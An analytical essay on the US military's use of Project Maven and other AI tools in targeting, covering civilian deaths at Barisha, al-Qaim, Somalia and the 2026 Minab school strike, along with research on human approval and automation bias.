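American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press in a vehicle with two friends. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's software detected the vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

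The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, but never released the results.

As far as outsiders can tell, the software worked correctly, because it detected a vehicle that was there. A more accurate detector would also have found it, and the three men might have driven home if the software had missed it. If they were labourers, as they appear to have been, the mistake came afterwards, when someone had to judge who was inside, which detecting a vehicle doesn't show. The alert could still have made the attack more likely, since the commander had to react during a raid to something nobody had been watching.

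Maven's part in the Barisha attack became public only in 2026, with Manson's book. Until then, editors could not have covered the attack as a story about AI, even if extinction risk had taken up little space. Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 briefly made the project national news, but it soon became exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and its budget is classified.

### Al-Qaim, February 2024

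On the night of 2 February 2024, the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three of its troops in Jordan. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away.

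In late 2024 the military said that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. An Air Force general later sent the al-Rawi family a two-line letter of condolence, and in July 2025 the military confirmed one civilian death, that of an adult man. Al-Rawi's brother says the family received no compensation from the US.

Reporters then asked whether AI had contributed. A spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and then that the military had "no way of knowing". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) says the second answer appears to contradict the first. The answers could both be true if the investigators found no indication of AI because they never looked for it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, and none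 had examined the technology used to choose the target.

Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the second answer implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. That would be a serious failing whether or not software chose the car.

CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage. If so, the car may have been the intended target and al-Rawi a bystander not counted in the estimate. AI would then have contributed to his death only by helping to put the car on the list. Airwars phrases its headline as a question, and the evidence doesn't settle it.

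### Somalia before and after Maven

Two cases cannot show whether AI raised or lowered the number of civilian deaths. Shabibi therefore turned to Somalia, where Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes since 2007. His analysis, which Airwars and The Intercept both published on 18 November 2026, compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. These are the figures as Bot Mutiny gives them from The Intercept's version, with deaths per strike worked out from the first two rows:

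| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

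The difference between the rates is also less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the chance that a strike harmed civilians had stayed the same, a gap this large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

The Intercept's article says that factors other than the software contributed, although its headline suggests the software was to blame. The most important was a change in the rules. Shortly before Maven arrived in 2017, Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules should raise both numbers in the calculation, because more strikes qualify and more of those have civilians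 nearby.

Later events also suggest that the rules for authorising strikes affected how many took place. Maven spread through the US military while Joe Biden was president, yet Truthout's *US Military Considers Civilians Expendable Despite New Harm Mitigation Plan* counted only 31 declared strikes in Somalia between his taking office and the article's publication. In January 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ended the requirement for White House approval of strikes outside formal war zones. The US carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, nearly double the previous record, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). A study of 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries, described in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia Caused Over 3,300 Civilian*, also linked the civilian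 toll to the rules on authorising strikes and on acceptable harm.

The dividing date is also a problem. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, but the troops there disconnected it. Some of the 153 strikes probably took place while the software was not in use, yet they still count as strikes after Maven.

Faster targeting probably doesn't explain the increase in strikes. Manson reports that computer vision raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000. In Somalia, even after the increase, the US struck only about once every five days. Maven could still have led to more strikes by finding people in footage that nobody would otherwise have watched. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can check. The Intercept's article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in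 enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The death counts are also minimums. According to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*, Airwars compiles them from official statements, Somali news, social media and other open sources. Better local reporting could therefore raise the count even if no more people died.

Official casualty figures would be a poor substitute. On 1 April 2018 a drone strike near El Buur killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The Intercept (2019) reported that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and took a year to admit the two deaths. According to The Intercept (2020), these two deaths were still the only civilian casualties that AFRICOM had accepted by February 2020 from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia, although its own files listed reports of at least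 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone.

Because of these gaps, no one can show that Maven failed to protect civilians either. Shabibi reasonably concludes from the figures that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but without it, deaths per strike might have risen further after the rules changed.

### The case that AI reduces civilian harm

In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2023) notes that the Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed to the mistake. Airwars found that poor surveillance video had contributed to civilian harm in other declassified cases.

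The evidence doesn't fully support a Maven team member's claim on LinkedIn that the ten people would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Software can't recover a detail that the camera never recorded, and Maven's first models had trouble telling a man from a child. But software can scan the whole picture continuously, which a tired analyst can't do, as it did when it found the person in the bushes.

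The best general evidence comes from CNA, a research organisation that has long studied civilian casualties for the US military. Its researchers Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski studied how thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen had led to civilian harm. In one, a pilot associated information about a threat with the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces. The researchers then matched such errors with existing kinds of AI, which led CNA to propose software that spots civilians near a target. Maven already used the same kind of object detection to find targets.

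This is good evidence that many civilians die through errors that software might catch, but it doesn't show that software has caught them. Showing that would require evidence that units using such tools harmed fewer civilians than similar units without them. CNA accepts that nothing will eliminate the problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties* reports that Palantir has demonstrated software that checks for civilians in or beside a proposed target, but a seller's demonstration at a trade show doesn't establish how the software performs in combat.

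Whether anyone builds the protective features depends on what the military asks for. Manson writes that Cukor wanted to stop the mistakes that killed civilians, allies and American troops. In *Rules of engagement*, a review of Manson's book, Cullen (2026) concludes that his team mainly wanted to save soldiers and gave civilian casualties little attention. Some of the first users did ask for help protecting both soldiers and civilians. Modern War Institute reports that special operations teams wanted to know whether the software's dots could signal enemy fighters or noncombatants around a target.

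Kraus raises the possibility that software could make each strike safer but still lead to more deaths by making strikes easier. With 2.4 times as many strikes in Somalia, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% just to keep the total at 25. Defenders of AI could therefore be right about deaths per strike even if critics are right about the total.

### What the military would have to disclose

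A real comparison needs strikes with AI and strikes without it, in the same country and under the same rules. For each strike, the military would have to publish:

- whether it used AI, at which steps, and which version of the software;
- what rules applied and at what level someone approved the strike;
- how long people reviewed the target and how many independent sources they checked, which are among the facts that Manson told Hendrix the public would need;
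- how many civilians the planners expected to harm, and how many the strike harmed.

It would also have to publish how many of the software's proposals people rejected. Otherwise, careful analysts could make bad software look good by rejecting its mistakes. Commanders may also turn to AI for the hardest targets, which would make it look worse than it is, so a fair comparison would match strikes by type and difficulty. Accuracy tests would need to report dates and terrain and define "accuracy". A commentary on AI targeting in Just Security finds that there is currently no clear standard for measuring compliance.

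Some of these records may already exist. People told Manson that every piece of data in these systems carries a tag, which would let investigators trace a decision. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, said in 2025 that it attaches a standard notice to intelligence produced with AI. The notices may have come too late for al-Rawi's case, but they should make it harder to answer "no way of knowing" about later strikes.

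The military could publish the results in the annual report on civilian harm that Congress requires. In the latest report, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). For each case, the Pentagon could also state whether AI helped select the target.

In Somalia, by contrast, the US military has disclosed less since spring 2025, when AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates. DeCamp (2026) writes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that AFRICOM had announced at least 104 strikes in 2026 by December, with almost no coverage in the American media. IBTimes UK observed in April that the world's attention was fixed on the war with Iran. If something pushed Somalia out of the news in 2026, that war is a likelier cause than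 concern about AI extinction risk.

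## The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while children were in class. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The US military had used Maven to prepare the opening attack. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but has not published its findings. Outsiders know about them only from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, including more than two dozen who spoke to Bloomberg.

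### How a school stayed on a target list

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Accounts differ by a few years on when a wall separated it from the base. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016, and a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says 2015. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a Bloomberg investigation that says the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had its own website and had been online for years.

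The site still had military connections. An IRGC naval installation was less than 100 yards away, the school may have kept some affiliation with the IRGC's navy, and the IRGC's commander opened a clinic at the site in 2025. These connections would not make a building full of children a lawful target, but they may help explain why nobody questioned the old label.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them, using a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the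 building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

In June the New York Times reported that the satellite pictures used for the targeting were seven years old and did not show a school. These details are hard to reconcile, because a seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, when the walls had stood for at least two years and commercial pictures already showed the football pitch. Either the image was older than that, or the school was visible and nobody recognised it. A newer picture would have solved the problem in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

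### The opening attack

In late February the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming air assault on Iran. Negotiations had just collapsed, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. IRGC naval sites were high on the list because the IRGC's navy can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which is close to Minab.

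Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the target database, had labelled the school as a target and passed the information to CENTCOM. The site then went into Maven with the other candidates. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the proposed target, and confidence that it was military stayed high. All four groups relied on the same wrong classification, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent checks would have been.

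Bethune (2026) writes that the air strikes on Iran began at 9:45 local time, and that by 10:00 staff at the school were reportedly calling parents to collect their children. A missile hit the school just under an hour later, before many families had arrived. Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawks. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the IRGC compound were the only places hit within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March. The military therefore probably hit the building it had aimed at, rather than hitting the school with a stray missile.

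The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That figure is an average across many teams, and it measures the pace of the strikes, not the time spent checking each target. Most of the checking took place earlier. If 50 people had worked twelve hours a day for three days to review 1,000 targets, with one person assigned to each target, they could have spent 108 minutes on each. Five people would have had less than 11 minutes for each. Nobody has published the real number of reviewers, so the time spent on the school could have been much longer than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer reported for a name on Lavender's list, or only a little longer.

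### How many people died

In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, also counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (WBOI, 2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives a toll of 157, including 123 children, and attributes it to independent investigators. Bloomberg also reports that at least 123 children were killed.

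Some earlier reports gave higher totals. Bethune wrote in March that at least 165 people had died, Military Times gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Lawfare gave at least 175, "mainly schoolgirls". The later figures are probably more accurate, since the prosecutor at least specified who the dead were. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

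### What Maven and Claude did

Katrina Manson described Maven's display to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots that carry information such as a site's coordinates and whether it is friendly or hostile. The system draws on more than 150 kinds of data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the system identified top-priority targets in the Iran campaign and helped choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information quickly and that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

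Reports of what Claude did inside Maven vary widely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the smallest role, in which the model scanned and summarised documents. Military Times writes that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That may instead be the number of targets the US struck, since Military Times, citing the Washington Post, says the whole system generated hundreds of coordinates in that time.

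None of these accounts describes what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab file. If Claude had summarised the file accurately, the summary would have repeated the mistake. A legal justification drafted from the same file would also have repeated it, even if it stated the law correctly.

According to Bloomberg, as relayed by NDTV, the military entered the school site into Maven already classified as an IRGC facility, and the site "emerged" as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven therefore did not find the school in the way it had found the labourers' vehicle near Barisha. It may have ranked the school highly enough to put it among the first strikes, but the wording leaves unclear whether Maven or planners using it made the recommendation. NDTV's headline makes a stronger claim, that an AI "kill chain" was behind the strike. A later Bloomberg article, printed in The Straits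 Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, says that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

### People or software?

People suspected almost immediately that AI was to blame for the strike. Lawfare attributes some of the speculation to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began days before the strike. By 11 March the New York Times had reported that a preliminary inquiry found the US at fault, probably because of outdated data. Officials told the newspaper that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause.

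Albergotti's sources for a Semafor article on 18 March were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They blamed the thousands of people who study intelligence and satellite photographs to build target lists before a war. The IRGC compound would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one selected in advance, and probably came from a list the US had compiled over decades. Maven's AI, by contrast, mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school.

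Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, also told Military Times that he thought the strike was "almost definitely" on coordinates somebody had supplied, though he had no inside knowledge.

Bloomberg's September investigation again identified AI as part of the explanation. Officials said that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed the old classification, the rush to finalise targets and cuts to the staff who protect civilians.

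Bloomberg's account conflicts with Albergotti's less than it might seem. Both begin with people who failed to update a record, but they differ on what counts as AI being to blame. Albergotti asked whether AI had made the mistake, while Bloomberg's sources were also concerned with people trusting AI to catch it. His argument that software could have spotted the school helps explain that trust, since some people using Maven seem to have assumed they already had such software.

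Bloomberg's account of the inquiry is probably more accurate, because its sources included officials who took part and it came six months later. But those officials could have had reasons to emphasise some failures over others. For example, an officer who had approved the target might prefer to blame a contractor's software, and someone who had opposed the staff cuts might prefer to blame those.

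Palantir replied that neither the quality of the data nor the detection of flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software to be to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. Palantir could therefore be right about its obligations even if officers were relying on Maven for a check it did not perform. (General evidence on automation bias makes such reliance plausible, but it can't show what happened in this case.)

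After the strike, Palantir changed Maven so it could re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors people might have missed. The change suggests that this check was technically feasible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since companies often add a feature after an accident their product did not cause.

### The UN finding

On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime at Minab. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on the city of Lamerd the same day as the Minab strike, which killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos. It is not a court and cannot bring charges, but prosecutors could use its findings later. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

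The mission's reasoning concerns the duties of distinction and precautions, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It found that the US had failed to update its databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective, although murals, signs and playgrounds identified it as a school and this information was public. The mission said that the failure "went beyond mere negligence" and that the US had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

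That finding of recklessness is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that everyone reviewing the target was confident it was military. A reviewer who sincerely believed the label was not aware of a substantial risk at that address. But the military as an institution had reason to know that its records were unreliable, because an analyst had noted the changes at Minab and auditors had criticised the database six years earlier. Whether that is enough for a crime may depend on whose knowledge counts. The mission had no access to the American files and, according to Shalev, wrote to Washington three times without receiving an answer.

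The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and a White House spokeswoman said that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. The legal finding depends little on whether Maven, Claude or a person working without AI put the school in the first wave, because the duty to verify a target would have been the same.

### What would have prevented it?

Correcting the target's database entry is the step most likely to have prevented the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that the US would have removed the target from its list if anyone had identified it as a school. The correction required only a way to get the existing 2019 note to the people who maintained the entry.

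But a correct entry would not have made the children safe, because the US would probably still have attacked the naval compound less than 100 yards away. Matviyuk considered that closeness the main problem. Still, planners who knew about the school would have had to include it in their estimate of civilian harm, and they could have struck the compound at night or used a smaller weapon.

More time would have helped only if people had used it to look at something new, because the wrong label had already gone uncorrected for years, through several reviews. The US chose when to start the war, so it was partly responsible for the shortage of time. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets is different from haste in combat, when a military has to respond to an attack. The military could have used extra days for "target vetting", a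 separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence. American doctrine makes it optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.

Civilian-harm specialists might have questioned the target when others had agreed on it, because their job is to ask who lives, works or studies nearby instead of whether the site is still a base. None reviewed the Minab site. Their review was not mandatory, and by then Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one.

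Even the old team could not have examined every target in a few days. If each review took an hour, ten specialists working twelve-hour days would have needed more than eight days to review 1,000 targets, and one specialist would have needed nearly twelve weeks. The team would have had to choose which sites to examine, and nobody can say whether it would have chosen Minab.

AI could have made that choice easier. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. The school was easy to find in public sources, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up. If such software had flagged one target in ten, ten specialists could have reviewed all the flagged sites in about ten hours, at an hour per site.

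The military already had computer vision that could check satellite images for changes. But according to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally requested this check only after noticing an anomaly themselves. At Minab they apparently noticed nothing, so they had no reason to request a check that could have alerted them. Checking every fixed target would have avoided this problem.

One risk of an automated check is that people may treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is valid. Military Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting program that was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 but reported 90% confidence. The safest version would let the software flag doubts about a target but never remove them.

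Of these measures, correcting the database is the most likely to have kept the school off the list. The automated comparison is the next most likely, provided someone had been available to read its warnings.

### Causes with no link to extinction risk

Much of this failure predates the public argument over AI extinction. The target database dates from the 1980s, the analyst wrote the unread note in 2019, and the auditors' criticism came in 2020, three years before the extinction statement. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017.

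The later decisions also have other explanations. The White House set the timetable for the attack after negotiations failed. Hegseth cut the civilian-harm staff, and a resolution to impeach him accuses him of treating legal restraints as obstacles to "maximum lethality". Nothing in the reporting suggests that fear of superintelligence influenced either decision, or that anyone moved those staff into AI safety work.

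A critic could suggest a link between concern about extinction risk and only one of the causes, over-reliance on Maven. People who constantly hear that AI may soon outwit humanity might expect a targeting platform to notice an old label. But NDTV reports that it remains unclear why staff expected this of Maven. They may simply have overestimated software that saved them hours of work. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, so the unpublished report may explain why they expected this.

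### What Congress asked and what has changed

Forty-six Democratic senators demanded an explanation of the strike, and then on 12 March, within two weeks of the attack, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth. They asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. They also asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a war crime. The Pentagon refused to answer publicly while its inquiry continued.

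These were good questions, but the first could lead to a misleading answer. An official could truthfully say that AI did not identify the school, because the site was already in the database, without mentioning that staff had relied on Maven to catch errors. It would have been better to ask what each system and reviewer had checked, and against which sources.

Later demands were mostly for the report itself:

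- **June.** Senators added a provision to the annual defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over its findings, according to Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*.
- **July.** Lawmakers publicly called for the findings again, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported.
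- **September.** Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced the impeachment resolution, which connects the strike to the cuts in civilian protection.
- **October.** More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran, including those at the school.

The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing the inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says it is still under way. If the Pentagon keeps saying this, the 30 days may never begin. A report sent to the committee might also stay secret.

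The administration has said very little on the record. Donald Trump at first suggested, without evidence, that Iran had hit the school. In May, according to Shalev, Cooper conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Yet in July Trump told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. An official told the Associated Press (2026), however, that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In October Hegseth's advisers told colleagues that the report would not come out before the elections of 3 November. By early December the Pentagon still appeared not to have released it.

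A lack of attention to AI probably did not cause this silence. Lawmakers named Maven in their questions within two weeks, and reporters from several large news organisations investigated the strike. Bloomberg published its findings in September, when extinction warnings returned to the news. Lawmakers kept pressing in October but had no way to make the Pentagon answer.

Meanwhile, the military has expanded its use of AI. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a programme of record, a status that usually brings stable funding, and told all branches to adopt it by September. In October CENTCOM held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, but there is no report that it has rebuilt its team of ten. Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News told NPR that month that the US had announced no compensation for the families.

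## Whether human approval of targets works

None of the people who reviewed the school at Minab as a target stopped the strike. Yet armed forces usually defend their use of AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. How reassuring this is depends on what that person's approval is meant to achieve. A reviewer might catch the software's mistakes. Approval might also show respect for the person who may be killed, by ensuring that another human being has considered whether to kill them. And it gives investigators someone to hold accountable afterwards. An approval may serve only some of these purposes. For example, an officer who signs without looking at the target can be held accountable but won't catch the software's mistakes.

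### Why have a person decide at all?

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, made the argument about answerability in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whom anyone could fairly blame. The programmers couldn't predict everything a learning system would do, and may have warned the buyer about this. The commander didn't choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

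One reply is that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon accepts responsibility for the results, as commanders do with long-range artillery. Sparrow thought it was unfair to hold the commander responsible if the machine really made its own choices.

Sparrow's test was whether blaming someone for a death would be fair, so human approval doesn't meet it just by putting an officer's name on the strike. The analyst in Airwars' fictional case had three minutes and no translator, and blaming that analyst for Christo's death would be only slightly fairer than blaming the commander of an autonomous weapon. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and so protect whoever designed the process.

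In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that it might be wrong to let a machine decide to kill even if it could follow the law. He thought a decision to take a life should involve deliberation by a person, who can hesitate or show mercy in a way a machine can't.

The trouble with this argument is that soldiers have long killed without such deliberation. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't think about each man in it, and few people consider a shell more degrading than a rifle bullet. The argument is more convincing for lists of named people, because there an army does decide about individuals, one at a time. The Israeli officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each name considered little except whether the person was a man, which is hardly what Heyns had in mind. (Some researchers doubt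 that such short reviews were the practice. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Washington Post for the view that the early reports were probably wrong and that the results reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.)

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for the results.

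By this definition, human approval of every target is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The Minab strike failed the tracking condition because the building had become a school and nothing in the process responded to that fact, regardless of how many people approved the target. A defensive system that shoots down incoming missiles might meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot. The definition's weak point is the phrase "relevant moral reasons". A system could respond perfectly to its commanders' wishes, including a rule that permits 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior fighter, and people would still disagree about whether it was under meaningful control.

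Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that machines could eventually behave better in war than soldiers do. A robot has no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and because it doesn't need to protect its own life, it can hold its fire until there is more certainty about the target. It could also report abuses by the troops around it. Arkin cited a US Army survey in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines admitted mistreating civilians or their property. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot that broke the law of war.

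Critics reply that nobody knows how to write the law of war as code. A program can check a target against a list of hospitals, but it would also have to judge whether a man with a shovel is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. An unemotional machine still applies whatever threshold its owners choose. Arkin's argument works better for software that can only object. Such software is useful even if its objections are right only some of the time.

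If software made fewer mistakes without human approval than with it, accuracy would no longer be a reason to require approval, but Sparrow's and Heyns's reasons would remain. However, a reviewer who can't tell a good proposal from a bad one does little for any of these three purposes, so all three arguments depend on how people behave when a machine advises them.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

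In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told volunteers that they were directing armed drones and that mistakes could kill children. Volunteers saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteer could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire.

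In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people reversed their judgement 58% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, held online with 423 participants, they reversed it 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference, as people followed a humanlike robot 68% of the time and a plain machine that communicated through a text box 65%.

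These numbers are alarming, but the volunteers had some reason to change their minds. They were only about 55% confident in their first answers, they had nothing more in the image to check, and nobody told them that the advice was random. They also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and people who are unsure should often defer to a partner they think is more capable. They were less willing to switch from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they didn't blindly follow the machine towards killing. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures.

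The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people trust machines in particular or advice in general. Horowitz and Kahn, two specialists in military technology, compared advice from AI and humans in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). In their study, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their own.

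Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. They switched most often when the adviser was a human described as thoroughly tested. When the adviser was described as still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A short course on AI might therefore make an officer more trusting than no course would. But switching to a correct answer counted the same as switching to a wrong one, so these figures measure how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them.

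Kahn and colleagues then gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The AI's advice was correct in about half of all these trials, so the rates when it was wrong are roughly twice as high. After adjusting for age, sex, background in AI and skill at the task, Kahn and colleagues estimate those rates at 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

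The cadets' results are the best evidence here that training might help. In the earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The cadets did do it differently, which undermines that premise, but the comparison can't show that their training was the cause. They were volunteers, they took the test three years later than the public did, and people who choose an army career may differ from others before any training.

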